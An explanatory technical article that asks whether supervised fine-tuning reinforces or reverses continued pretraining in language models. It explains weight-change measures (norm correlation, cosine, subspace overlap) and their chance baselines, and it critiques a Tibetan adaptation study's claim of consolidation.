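# Does supervised fine-tuning build on or overwrite continued pretraining? The evidence from weight changes

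## Training stages and what it means to build on or overwrite an update

Continued pretraining and supervised fine-tuning are two training stages that developers use to adapt an existing language model to a new language or a specialist field. In continued pretraining (CPT), the model trains on raw text, such as Tajik schoolbooks or telecom standards. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it trains on prompts paired with the responses its developers want. Both stages change the same weights, and SFT normally comes second, so it might add to the changes CPT made, undo them, or leave them largely unchanged.

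### What the two stages train on

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding matrix turns each token into a list of numbers, a stack of layers transforms the list, and an output head turns the result into a probability for every possible next token. Most of the computation in a layer consists of multiplying the list by weight matrices, which are tables of numbers called weights. In Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, each layer has seven large matrices, four for exchanging information between tokens and three for processing each token on its own.

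Training adjusts the model's weights in small, repeated steps. At each step, an algorithm measures how badly the model predicted some text, then changes each weight slightly in the direction that would improve the prediction. The learning rate sets the size of the steps. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, and the base model is the checkpoint from before either adaptation stage.

CPT carries on with the kind of training that produced the base model in the first place. For a text with tokens x₁ to x_T, it lowers the loss

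L_CPT = − Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where P is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. *Towards Open Foundation Language Model and Corpus for Macedonian* (2025) sets out this objective for a typical small-language project. Nobody has to label or translate anything, so a pile of web pages and scanned books will do.

SFT needs pairs, each with a prompt x and a desired response y. In the notation of Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, its loss is

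L_SFT = − Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The SFT loss is summed over the response tokens only, so the model reads the prompt but isn't trained to predict it. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) discusses a variant called Instruction Modelling, which also includes the prompt tokens in the sum. This makes SFT the same as CPT on an unusual kind of text. The two stages share the prediction task and the weights, but differ in the text and in which tokens count toward the loss.

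The two stages also differ a good deal in scale. *Soro* (Liashkov, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues, 2026) describes a Tajik-language chatbot built on Gemma 3, trained with CPT on 1.9 billion tokens and then SFT on 40,000 question-and-answer examples. For the larger of its two models, CPT took about 380 processor-hours on high-end chips and SFT took about 16.

### Why CPT usually comes first

The standard argument is that CPT supplies knowledge of the domain and SFT shapes how the model responds. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report on adapting a DeepSeek model to operations research (the mathematics of planning and scheduling), supports this by counting the original model's mistakes. When the prompts included five worked examples, format and programming-interface errors fell from 199 to 59. The model could evidently produce the right form already, so SFT only had to make it do so reliably. Other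 errors, such as allowing a fractional number of workers in a staffing problem, often remained even with the examples. The report treats these as gaps in knowledge that CPT should fill before SFT starts.

There is also direct evidence that CPT after instruction tuning damages a model's ability to follow instructions. Jindal, Badrinath and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning*, continued pretraining an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model on recent news. After a billion tokens, its score on IFEval, which tests whether responses obey checkable instructions such as a minimum word count, had dropped from 53.4% to 41.0%, while its score on MMLU, a broad exam of factual knowledge, had risen slightly. They report that CPT on the base model followed by instruction tuning preserves both the new knowledge and the ability to follow instructions. If a tuned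 version of the original base model already exists, though, they recommend saving the compute of tuning again by subtracting the original base weights from the tuned ones and adding the difference to the base model after CPT.

Continued pretraining (CPT) does not always start from a base model. The Macedonian project started CPT from an instruction-tuned Llama and then ran supervised fine-tuning (SFT), presumably so that SFT would repair whatever CPT had damaged.

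Developers usually run CPT before SFT, in effect betting that SFT harms the results of CPT less than CPT would harm the results of SFT. This is plausible, since SFT is short and developers tend to run it at a lower learning rate. But Jindal and colleagues' result is that training on raw text erodes instruction following, which doesn't show how training on instruction data affects knowledge learned from raw text.

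### Increments and cumulative change

Suppose a developer saves three checkpoints: W₀ (base), W₁ (after CPT) and W₂ (after SFT). Subtracting one from another, weight by weight, gives three differences:

- d₁ = W₁ − W₀, the CPT increment
- d₂ = W₂ − W₁, the SFT increment
- c = W₂ − W₀ = d₁ + d₂, the cumulative change after both stages

An increment is the weights after a stage minus the weights just before that stage. The cumulative change is the weights after a stage minus the base weights, so it includes every earlier increment. The two are the same for the first stage, which is one reason people confuse them in later stages.

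*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced the term "task vector" for fine-tuned weights minus pretrained weights. The term is clear for a single stage of fine-tuning, but with two stages, a task vector measured from the base is c, which includes the whole CPT increment, d₁. Comparing c with d₁ therefore means comparing a sum with one of its parts.

### Reinforce, reverse or leave alone

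Each difference is a long list of numbers, and it helps to picture it as an arrow with a length and a direction. The question of what SFT did to the CPT update then has an exact form. Split the second arrow into a piece that lies along the first and a remainder perpendicular to it:

d₂ = a·d₁ + r, with a = (d₁ · d₂) / (d₁ · d₁)

The dot between two arrows means "multiply matching entries and add the results". This split is unique. *Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition* (2026) applies the same algebra to the numbers a model computes as it runs, and the algebra works just as well on weights.

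If a is positive, SFT reinforces the CPT update by pushing further the same way. If a is negative, SFT reverses it, at least in part. If a is near zero, SFT leaves the update alone and moves off to the side. Adding the two increments gives

c = (1 + a)·d₁ + r

so 1 + a is the share of the CPT update that remains, along its own direction, in the final weights. At a = −0.5 half of it is left, and at a = −1 none.

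A toy model with two weights makes this concrete. The base weights are (1, 1) and CPT moves them to (3, 2), so d₁ = (2, 1). Here are four things SFT might do next:

| What SFT does | Weights after SFT | d₂ | a | r | Cumulative change c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforces | (4, 2.5) | (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | (0, 0) | (3, 1.5) |
| Reverses | (2, 1.5) | (−1, −0.5) | −0.5 | (0, 0) | (1, 0.5) |
| Leaves alone | (2, 4) | (−1, 2) | 0 | (−1, 2) | (1, 3) |
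| Reinforces and moves sideways | (3, 4.5) | (0, 2.5) | 0.5 | (−1, 2) | (2, 3.5) |

In the "Reverses" row, SFT has undone half of what CPT did, but the cumulative change (1, 0.5) still points in exactly the same direction as d₁, so only the increment shows the reversal.

"Leaves alone" describes the net effect. In that row, CPT had raised both weights. SFT lowers the first and raises the second, and the two effects cancel in the sum. In a real model with billions of weights, *a* could likewise be near zero because SFT reinforces the CPT update in some matrices and reverses it in others. Computing *a* separately for each matrix is safer, though cancellation can still happen within a matrix.

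The value of a also depends on the length of d₂. If the SFT increment is a tenth as long as the CPT increment, a must lie between −0.1 and 0.1 whatever the direction. A small a could therefore mean that SFT moved the weights nearly perpendicular to the CPT increment, or only that it didn't move them far. Comparing the lengths of a·d₁ and r distinguishes the two cases, as does a similarity measure that ignores length.

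### Weights and abilities

People use "overwrite" and "consolidate" to describe changes to both a model's weights and its capabilities. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) describes how new training can overwrite the weights that earlier tasks depend on. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) describe new information overwriting "previously learned capabilities". The two meanings are easy to confuse because overwriting weights seems to explain the loss of capabilities.

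Training adds increments to the weights, so it never literally overwrites them the way saving a file replaces the old version. In the terms above, the closest thing to overwriting is a negative value of a. But a can be negative without the model losing any ability, and the model can lose an ability while a stays at zero.

*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) shows how weak the connection can be. Setting one of Mistral-7B's roughly seven billion weights to zero cut its score on a test of school science questions from 80.3% to 25.6%, about the score expected from guessing. In five other models, zeroing two of the largest weights barely changed the scores. If someone had made the Mistral edit just after CPT, *a* would have been practically zero and the CPT update would have been intact almost everywhere, but the model could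 no longer have answered the questions.

Weight changes can sometimes signal a lost ability. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, found that CPT on a new language without any English data damaged a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. This loss occurred early, alongside a large shift in the weights, but accuracy on tasks in the new language showed the harm only later. A behavioural test can therefore also miss a loss if it measures the wrong ability.

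Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of an earlier ability caused by later training. Psychologists described it in small neural networks in 1989. It has to be established by testing behaviour rather than by examining weights. No agreed threshold separates it from ordinary forgetting, and average scores can hide losses. In one of Öncel and colleagues' models, CPT turned 26.0% of the answers to a set of true-or-false questions from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, but the average shows only the net gain.

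Estimates of how much SFT forgets vary widely. The fine-tuned models in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) lost 33.2 percentage points of general ability on average, whereas *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) reports low to moderate forgetting from instruction tuning under current practice. Training settings probably account for some of the gap. Joshi and colleagues compared two SFT runs whose final scores on a new tool-use task differed by about one point. The run with the lower learning rate and smaller batches (fewer examples per step) kept 9.27 points more of the model's earlier abilities.

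When SFT follows CPT, it may damage abilities the base model already had, such as following instructions in English, and it may also damage what CPT has just added. Most studies of forgetting examine only one of these losses. The second is the one that matters for whether SFT builds on CPT.

### Why it matters to people who adapt models

For a small language, CPT uses most of the money and nearly all of the text. If SFT partly reverses CPT, some of that investment is wasted, and developers should fine-tune more gently or mix raw text back in. If SFT reinforces CPT, these precautions may be unnecessary, and a very low learning rate can leave a model poor at following instructions. Liashkov and colleagues cut the learning rate for SFT to a fifth of its CPT value in the larger Soro model, expressly to protect the Tajik it had learned. They then averaged the weights with those of the original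 Gemma 3 to recover general abilities lost during the adaptation. The model is now part of a pilot in 100 schools in Tajikistan.

Similar risks apply to specialist models. *SFT-as-Context* includes a version of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on nutrition. The model recognised 99.6% of queries unrelated to food before fine-tuning and 10.7% afterwards.

Evidence from weights is especially appealing here because good tests are scarce. Liashkov and colleagues had to write much of their own Tajik test suite. Subtracting one checkpoint from another requires no test questions or native speakers, so it would save much of that work if it could show that SFT had preserved the effects of CPT.

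In *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2025) reported a correlation of about 1.0 between the per-layer weight changes from continued pretraining and those from supervised fine-tuning. They concluded that fine-tuning "consolidates rather than overwrites" what continued pretraining had established.

That conclusion could mean that the two updates fall in the same layers, that they share directions within those layers, or that the model retained its Tibetan. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. In the toy table, the SFT increments in the "Reinforces" and "Reverses" rows are the same size, so measuring size alone would not show whether SFT had reinforced or reversed the earlier update.

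## How agreement between two weight changes is measured

Researchers compare two weight changes by their sizes in each layer, their directions, or the set of directions each one uses. The result means little without the value that two unrelated changes would produce, and this chance level varies widely between measures. A cosine similarity of 0.001 between two updates to a large model can be well above chance, while a subspace alignment ratio of 0.7 can be exactly at chance.

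The comparison has to be between weight changes because whole checkpoints are nearly always similar. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) compared eight models before and after post-training and found cosine similarities all above 0.99. In Qwen2.5-7B, the change was only about 1.5% as large as the weights, so the two checkpoints would have been almost parallel whatever the model had learned.

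### Correlation of norm profiles

The norm of a weight change is its length as an arrow. To compute it, square every entry, add the squares and take the square root. Doing this separately for each layer or weight matrix gives a norm profile. The usual way to compare two profiles is the Pearson correlation

r = Σ(xₗ − x̄)(yₗ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xₗ − x̄)² · Σ(yₗ − ȳ)²)

where xₗ and yₗ are the norms of the two changes in layer l, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. If the layers fall exactly on a rising straight line when plotted, r is 1, even if one change is ten times the size of the other. The figure of about 1.0 that Chen and colleagues reported for Tibetan is a correlation of this kind.

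For n layers, correlations between unrelated profiles scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.58 for four layers and 0.05 for the 435 components in the Tibetan study. In a real model, unrelated updates can easily exceed this, because the model's matrices differ so much in size. If every weight moves by a typical amount s, the change to a matrix with m weights has a norm of s√m. The change to an embedding matrix with 300 million weights would then have a norm nearly 400 times that of the change to a list of 2,000 weights. Two updates of pure random noise would both show this pattern, so their norm profiles would correlate almost perfectly.

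Dividing each norm by √m removes this effect and leaves the typical movement per weight. Some similarity will probably remain, because training tends to change certain parts of a model more than others. In *Diffract*, Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026) ran CPT separately on mathematics, instruction data and ordinary text, and found very similar norm profiles for all three. The correlation with an update trained on unrelated data is therefore a fairer baseline.

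The norm profile also doesn't show the direction of each change, which affects the size of the cumulative change. Suppose CPT changes a layer by 1 and SFT then changes it by 0.6. The cumulative change is 1.6 if the two changes point the same way, 0.4 if they point in opposite directions, and √(1² + 0.6²) = 1.17, by Pythagoras' theorem, if they are perpendicular.

| Layer | CPT increment | SFT increment | Cumulative, if SFT is perpendicular | Cumulative, if SFT reinforces | Cumulative, if SFT reverses |
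|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.17 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 2.01 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.5 | 4.03 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.3 | 8.01 | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| Correlation with CPT norms | 1 | −0.35 | 0.9998 | 0.9984 | 0.9985 |

The norms of the two increments correlate at about −0.35. With only four layers, this is no evidence of a relationship, since unrelated profiles would give a correlation at least that far from zero about two-thirds of the time. Yet the CPT norms correlate almost perfectly with the cumulative norms in all three cases. From those correlations alone, one cannot tell whether SFT extended the CPT update or partly undid it, or that SFT made its largest change in the layer where CPT made its smallest.

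### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity compares directions and ignores size. For two increments at an angle θ to each other,

cos θ = (d₁ · d₂) / (‖d₁‖ ‖d₂‖)

where ‖d‖ is the norm of d. A value of 1 means that the increments point the same way, 0 that they are perpendicular and −1 that they are opposed. If ρ is the size of the second increment divided by the size of the first, the number a that measures reinforcement or reversal is simply ρ cos θ.

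The cosine between two random directions in a space of N dimensions averages zero and is typically about 1/√N in size. This is because the axes can be rotated so that the first direction lies along one of them, which makes the cosine a single coordinate of the other direction. The squares of that direction's N coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/N. In a model with four billion weights, two random directions therefore typically have a cosine of around 0.000016 in size.

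This makes very small cosines hard to interpret without a calculation. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) trained a four-billion-weight Qwen model on the same tasks in two ways, once by following gradients and once by trying random changes to the weights and combining them according to how well they scored. The cosines between the two resulting weight changes were 0.0001 to 0.00027, which the paper calls nearly orthogonal. That description is fair, but the cosines are still 6 to 17 times the 1/√N level. The changes probably shared a real component, though it made up less than a ten-millionth of either change's squared length.

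The 1/√N figure also assumes that at least one of the changes is equally likely to point in any direction, which isn't true of real training. If two updates change only the same million weights, for example, the typical chance cosine rises to 0.001, however large the rest of the model is. As with norm profiles, a training run on unrelated data is a more demanding baseline than random numbers.

A single cosine for the whole model, like a single value of a, can hide reinforcement in some matrices and reversal in others. Large changes also count for more than small ones, so a few matrices can determine the result. Computing a cosine for each matrix helps with both problems.

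Cosine similarity can also miss a relationship within one matrix. If two changes alter the same outputs but respond to different inputs, their cosine is zero, as it would be if they had nothing in common. *No Task Left Behind* (Marczak, Magistri and colleagues, 2025) studied model merging, in which developers add together the weight changes from several separately trained models. The paper compared each task's change with the merged change and found no clear link between their cosine and how much of that task's improvement the merged model kept. A measure based on subspaces was much more closely linked to the improvement kept.

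### Subspace overlap

A subspace is the set of directions that can be made by combining a few basic ones, as two directions on a tabletop combine to give every direction along its surface. To find the main subspaces of a weight change, researchers use the singular value decomposition (SVD). It rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part measures how far the input points along one direction, the right singular vector v, multiplies the result by a strength, the singular value σ, and adds that amount to the output along another direction, the left singular vector u. The v's are perpendicular to one another, and so are the u's. The parts are ordered from strongest to weakest, so the first few left singular vectors of a weight change span the outputs it alters most, and the first few right singular vectors span the inputs it is most sensitive to.

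Borodin and colleagues offer some evidence that these directions matter more than the strengths. They took models that had been through CPT and replaced the singular values of the weights with those from before CPT, but kept the new singular vectors. The models performed as well as they had before the replacement.

Principal angles compare two subspaces. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes how to find them, though it applies them to a model's internal activity instead of its weights. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest among the directions perpendicular to those already chosen, and the process continues until the smaller subspace has no directions left. In practice, software computes the angles from two matrices, U_A and U_B, whose columns are the singular vectors that span each subspace.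 The singular values of U_AᵀU_B are the cosines of the principal angles θ₁ to θₖ.

Averaging the squares of the cosines gives the overlap measure used in *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026):

overlap = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θₖ) / k

It is 1 when two k-dimensional subspaces coincide and 0 when every direction in one is perpendicular to every direction in the other.

For random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space, the expected overlap is k/d. As with cosines, this is because a random direction's squared length is, on average, spread evenly over d perpendicular axes, and the subspace contains k of them. A measured overlap therefore has to be judged against k/d. For example, the floor and a wall of a room are both planes in three dimensions, so k is 2 and d is 3. They meet in a line, so one principal angle is 0°, and the other is 90°. Their overlap is 0.5, which is lower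 than the average of 0.67 for two random planes.

In a language model, k is often very small compared with d. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) used 4 dimensions out of 5,120, where the agreement expected by chance is 0.00078, and confirmed that figure by simulation. When agreement is measured as an angle, the value expected by chance is close to 90°. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) found an average of 88.7° between small random subspaces in about 4,000 dimensions.

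Real updates beat these baselines quite easily. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) compared the top 16 left singular vectors of different fine-tuning updates. Overlap with random subspaces was 0.02 to 0.04. Overlap between updates trained on unrelated data was 0.10 to 0.22, even though their cosines were only 0.001 to 0.006. In one small model, SmolLM2, runs that differed only in their random seed overlapped by 0.34 to 0.51. The paper concludes that fine-tuning uses certain directions whatever the data. An overlap of 0.15 between CPT and SFT would therefore be several times the chance level, but it would not show that SFT had built on CPT in particular.

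The choice of k matters too, because a random direction lies closer to a larger subspace. A small angle is therefore strong evidence of agreement only when k is small. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, keep enough singular vectors to account for 99% of a change's variance. They then average the angles between one change's singular vectors and their projections onto the other change's subspace. In their 768-dimensional model, a random direction would lie at about 45° to the subspace if 384 vectors were needed, and at about 17° if 700 were.

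#### The subspace alignment ratio

Principal angles treat all k directions as equally important, however strong or weak they are in the update. The subspace alignment ratio, which Marczak and colleagues introduced, takes some account of strength. It projects the whole of one change, A, onto the main left singular vectors of another, B, and reports how much of A's norm is left:

SAR(A, B) = ‖U_B U_Bᵀ A‖ / ‖A‖

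If A lies entirely within B's main output directions, the ratio is 1. The ratio isn't symmetric, since a narrow change can fit inside a broad one but not the other way round. *Geometry Conflict* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses right singular vectors instead, and averages the results of comparing A with B and B with A. It also proposes a measure called geometry conflict, which takes the strengths of both changes into account.

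Because the ratio uses norms and not squared norms, its chance level is about √(k/d). With k = 16 and d = 2,048, that is 0.088, whereas the chance level of the squared ratio is 0.0078. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) proves that the squared ratio averages exactly k/d for a random subspace, however unevenly the size of the change is spread across directions. The unsquared ratio averages slightly less than √(k/d). *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) accounts for chance by dividing each measured projection by the average for random subspaces of the same dimension, which is sensible for any measure of this kind.

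Some versions count a change as overlapping if it falls in either the main input directions or the main output directions, which roughly doubles the chance level when k is small. The formula in *GCPO* (2026) gives a chance level of 0.0156 for 16 dimensions on each side of a 2,048-by-2,048 matrix.

Marczak and colleagues set k by keeping enough directions of the merged change to leave out no more than 5% of its norm. If the change spreads over many directions, k could be large, and if k were half the dimensions, the chance level would be 0.71. They report ratios of 0.75 to 0.87 between individual tasks and the merged change, which are difficult to judge without knowing k. Their main result is that tasks with higher ratios kept more of their improvement, with a correlation of 0.88. The chance level can't explain these differences between tasks, because every task in that comparison shared the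 same k.

#### Why overlap ignores sign

Reversing a change flips the sign of every entry, but it doesn't alter which directions the change uses. A road runs along the same line whether the traffic is going north or south. Suppose that a matrix has two inputs and two outputs, and that CPT raises the weight connecting input 1 to output 1. Here are four things SFT might do next:

| What SFT does | Cosine similarity | Overlap of output directions | Overlap of input directions |
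|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the same weight again | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lowers the same weight | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Raises the weight from input 2 to output 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Raises the weight from input 2 to output 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Overlap is the same in the first two rows, even though one change reinforces the CPT update and the other reverses it. The subspace alignment ratio can't distinguish reinforcement from reversal either, because a change and its negative have the same norm. In the third row, overlap shows a relationship that cosine similarity does not show, but only when it is measured on the output side.

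In larger matrices, two changes can use the same inputs and outputs but pair them differently. Both overlaps are then 1, but the cosine can still be 0.

When two updates share a subspace, researchers need other evidence to know what the later update did there. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the first steps of training on a new task stayed in nearly the same space as the update for an earlier task. The angles alone were equally consistent with training reinforcing the earlier update, but the researchers also had measurements of the model's errors, which supported their interpretation that the model was undoing it.

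### What happens when one change contains the other

All of these measures can give misleading results if one change is part of the other, as d₁ is part of the cumulative change.

The effect on cosine similarity follows from a short calculation. Measure lengths in units of the first increment, so that d₁ has length 1 and d₂ has length ρ. The dot product of d₁ with the sum is

d₁ · (d₁ + d₂) = 1 + ρ cos θ

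and the squared length of the sum is

‖d₁ + d₂‖² = 1 + 2ρ cos θ + ρ²

Dividing the dot product by the two lengths gives

cos(d₁, d₁ + d₂) = (1 + ρ cos θ) / √(1 + 2ρ cos θ + ρ²)

The table shows the nested cosine and the share of the CPT update that remains along its own direction, for several true values of cos θ. It uses ρ = 0.156, the ratio of the average sizes in the Tibetan study.

| True cosine between the increments | Cosine between d₁ and the cumulative change | Share of the CPT update remaining |
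|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 116% |
| 0.5 | 0.992 | 108% |
| 0 | 0.988 | 100% |
| −0.5 | 0.989 | 92% |
| −1 | 1 | 84% |

A second increment perpendicular to the first still produces a nested cosine of 0.988. One that directly undoes part of the first produces exactly 1, the same as perfect reinforcement, because shortening a vector doesn't change its direction. No second increment of this relative size could bring the nested cosine below √(1 − ρ²), which also rounds to 0.988, so the nested cosine would fall between 0.988 and 1 whatever SFT did.

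The other measures are affected in the same way. In each layer, the norm of the cumulative change must lie between (1 − ρ) and (1 + ρ) times the norm of d₁, so if ρ is small in every layer, the cumulative norm profile must closely match the CPT profile. Subspace measures are affected when d₁ is much stronger than d₂, because the main singular vectors of the sum then come mostly from d₁. Marczak and colleagues' ratios of 0.75 to 0.87 are also based on comparing each task's weight change with a sum that includes it, so part of that agreement reflects each change being compared with itself.

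*ACLArena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines a model trained on four skills in sequence. The total weight changes from the base model, measured after each of the last two stages, had a cosine of 0.98. But the separate changes that reinforcement learning made for each skill had cosines between −0.004 and 0.004. The paper warns against treating the high cosine as a sign that the tasks are similar.

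Nesting can also make the cosine low, when a small early change becomes part of a much larger total. In the same model, the change from the first stage, mathematics, had a cosine of about 0.08 with the later cumulative changes. Wang and colleagues say that later training had almost entirely rotated the mathematics direction away. But the cosine would be the same if the later increments together were perpendicular to the first and about twelve times as long, and in that case the whole mathematics update would still be there.

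### Recovering the cosine from three norms

Anyone with all three checkpoints can avoid the problem by subtracting W₁ from W₂ and comparing the two increments directly. Papers often publish only norms. If they give the norms of both increments and of the cumulative change, the missing cosine can still be worked out, because the three changes form a triangle and the lengths of a triangle's sides fix its angles. Rearranging the expression for the squared length of the sum gives a version of the law of cosines:

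cos θ = (‖d₁ + d₂‖² − ‖d₁‖² − ‖d₂‖²) / (2 ‖d₁‖ ‖d₂‖)

In layer 3 of the invented model, the increments have norms of 4 and 0.5. If the cumulative norm is 3.5, the formula gives (12.25 − 16 − 0.25) / 4 = −1, a full reversal of direction. A cumulative norm of 4.5 gives 1, and one of √16.25, or about 4.03, gives 0. All three norms from the same layer can therefore distinguish these cases, which the correlation of norms across layers could not.

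The method is sensitive to rounding when the second increment is small. At ρ = 0.156, a 1% error in the cumulative norm shifts the estimated cosine by about 0.07. An estimate outside the range −1 to 1 means the three norms can't be the sides of one triangle, perhaps because of rounding or averaging.

The law of cosines holds exactly for a single matrix, and for the whole model if each norm is the square root of the sum of the layers' squared norms. It doesn't generally hold for the average of the layers' norms. When the two changes in the invented model are perpendicular, the average norms are 3.75, 0.4 and 3.803, and the formula gives a cosine of 0.08 instead of 0. Chen and colleagues published averages for all three differences, so the method can give only a rough answer for their model.

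The table sets out what each measure can and cannot distinguish when it compares separate increments.

| Measure | Chance level | Can distinguish | Cannot distinguish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm-profile correlation | Near 0 in theory, but close to 1 when matrices differ greatly in size | Changes concentrated in the same layers from changes concentrated in different ones | Reinforcing, reversing and perpendicular changes |
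| Cosine similarity | About 1/√N for N weights, and higher if both changes use few of them | Reinforcing from reversing | Perpendicular changes that share input or output directions from those that share neither |
| Subspace overlap (principal angles) | k/d for the average squared cosine | Shared from separate input or output directions | Reinforcing from reversing; strong from weak use of a direction |
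| Subspace alignment ratio | About √(k/d) | A change that lies mostly within another's main directions from one that lies mostly outside them | Reinforcing from reversing |

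## Layer-by-layer magnitudes: the Tibetan study

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, on Tibetan in two stages, CPT and then SFT, and measured how far each stage moved each part of the model. They claim that SFT consolidated CPT, based mainly on a correlation between the sizes of the two updates. But a more direct estimate from their table of norms suggests that in a typical matrix, SFT moved the weights in a direction almost perpendicular to the CPT update.

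### Training and test results

CPT used 200,000 Tibetan texts and a learning rate of 0.00005. SFT used 50,000 examples, 80% of them Tibetan tasks and 20% Chinese, at a learning rate of 0.00001. The translation pairs in the SFT set came from the same sources as the CPT text. If SFT ever builds on CPT, it should do so here, because most of its data was in the same language and some came from the same sources.

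The main test was perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 3 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among three equally likely tokens.

| | Base model | After CPT | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Tibetan | 2.98 | 1.61 | 1.54 |
| Same figure as loss per token | 1.09 | 0.48 | 0.43 |

CPT accounts for about 93% of the fall in loss. The base model's perplexity of 2.98 looks surprisingly good for a model that had seen little Tibetan, probably because of how Qwen splits text. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the tokenizer works on bytes, the units in which computers store text. A Tibetan letter takes up three bytes, and the first is the same for every letter. Where the tokenizer breaks letters into bytes, a model can predict many tokens correctly without knowing any Tibetan, so these perplexities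 aren't comparable with those for English.

The small improvement after SFT, from 1.61 to 1.54, is the study's best evidence that the model retained its ability in Tibetan. But the test sets were "filtered to match the sequence length constraints of each stage". If the filtering left different texts for each stage, that difference could explain part of the improvement.

Chen and colleagues also tested translation from Chinese into Tibetan. Over the whole adaptation, BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one, rose from 0.046 to 0.261. The chrF score, which does the same with sequences of characters, rose from 2.2 to 6.6. The final model probably still translated very badly, although the paper calls the gains substantial and BLEU grew more than fivefold. chrF normally runs from 0 to 100, so 6.6 is very low. If BLEU is on a 0-to-100 scale too, 0.261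 is close to nothing. On a 0-to-1 scale it would be respectable, but then the chrF result would be hard to explain. If the model did translate that badly, the translation scores are weak evidence about whether SFT preserved a skill, because there wasn't much skill to preserve.

### The weight changes

For the weight analysis, Chen and colleagues split the model into 435 components and computed the norm of three differences in each.

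| Difference | Mean norm over 435 components |
|---|---|
| CPT increment (base to CPT) | 2.29 |
| Cumulative change (base to SFT) | 2.33 |
| SFT increment (CPT to SFT) | 0.358 |

The largest changes were in the token embeddings and the output head, followed by the MLP matrices in the middle and later layers. (The MLP, or feed-forward network, is the part of each layer that processes tokens one at a time.) The correlation between the CPT and SFT norms was about 1.0.

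The paper concludes from this that CPT builds a Tibetan "semantic manifold" and that SFT improves the model's performance on tasks "with minimal representational disruption". A manifold here is a curved surface in the space of the model's internal states, on which the states for Tibetan text would lie. The claim that SFT preserved this surface is about directions and what the model computes, and the norms don't measure either.

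The average weight change from SFT was less than a sixth the size of the one from CPT. A smaller change is expected, because SFT used a quarter as many examples and a fifth of the learning rate. Small changes tend to limit forgetting whether or not SFT builds on CPT.

### 435 components, one of them counted twice

The paper's abstract says the weight analysis covered "435 layers in Qwen3-4B", but the rest of the study uses a different model. Counting the components shows which model was analyzed.

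Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers, each with 12 components: four attention matrices, three MLP matrices, three lists of biases (numbers the model adds after multiplying by a matrix) and two lists of normalisation weights. The layers therefore have 432 components in total. The embedding matrix, the output head and a final normalisation list bring the model's total to 435.

Qwen3-4B also has 36 layers, but according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), its designers removed the three lists of biases and added a normalisation step to the attention mechanism, which needs two new lists. That gives 11 components per layer and 399 in total. The analysis almost certainly used Qwen2.5-3B, and the name in the abstract is a mistake.

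A more important problem is that the total of 435 is possible only if the analysis counted one matrix twice. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* lists the 3B model as having tied embeddings, which means that a single matrix serves as both the embedding matrix and the output head. Qwen's model card is consistent with this, since it gives 3.09 billion weights in all and 2.77 billion outside the embeddings, and the difference leaves room for only one matrix of the embedding's size. Software that lists a model's weights can easily include this matrix under both names.

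Unless training somehow separated the two copies, the embeddings and the output head are one matrix, so the finding that adaptation concentrates in them isn't evidence that the model changed most at both ends. The correlation also counts this most-changed matrix twice.

### What a correlation near 1 could mean

A correlation of norms can't show a shared direction or a shared subspace. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Understanding Affective Adaptation in Multimodal Foundation Models*, which studies models fine-tuned to recognise emotions. In one of them, AffectGPT, they reversed the sign of the fine-tuning update to one kind of MLP matrix, the gate projection, and left every other update as it was. The score fell from 76.30 to 55.97, even though the two versions have the same update norms, which would correlate at 1.

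Chen and colleagues define all three differences, but they also don't say which one is on the SFT axis of the plot with r ≈ 1.0. It could be the cumulative change or the SFT increment, and the meaning of the correlation depends on which.

If it was the cumulative change, a correlation near 1 was almost guaranteed whatever SFT did, because most of that change came from CPT.

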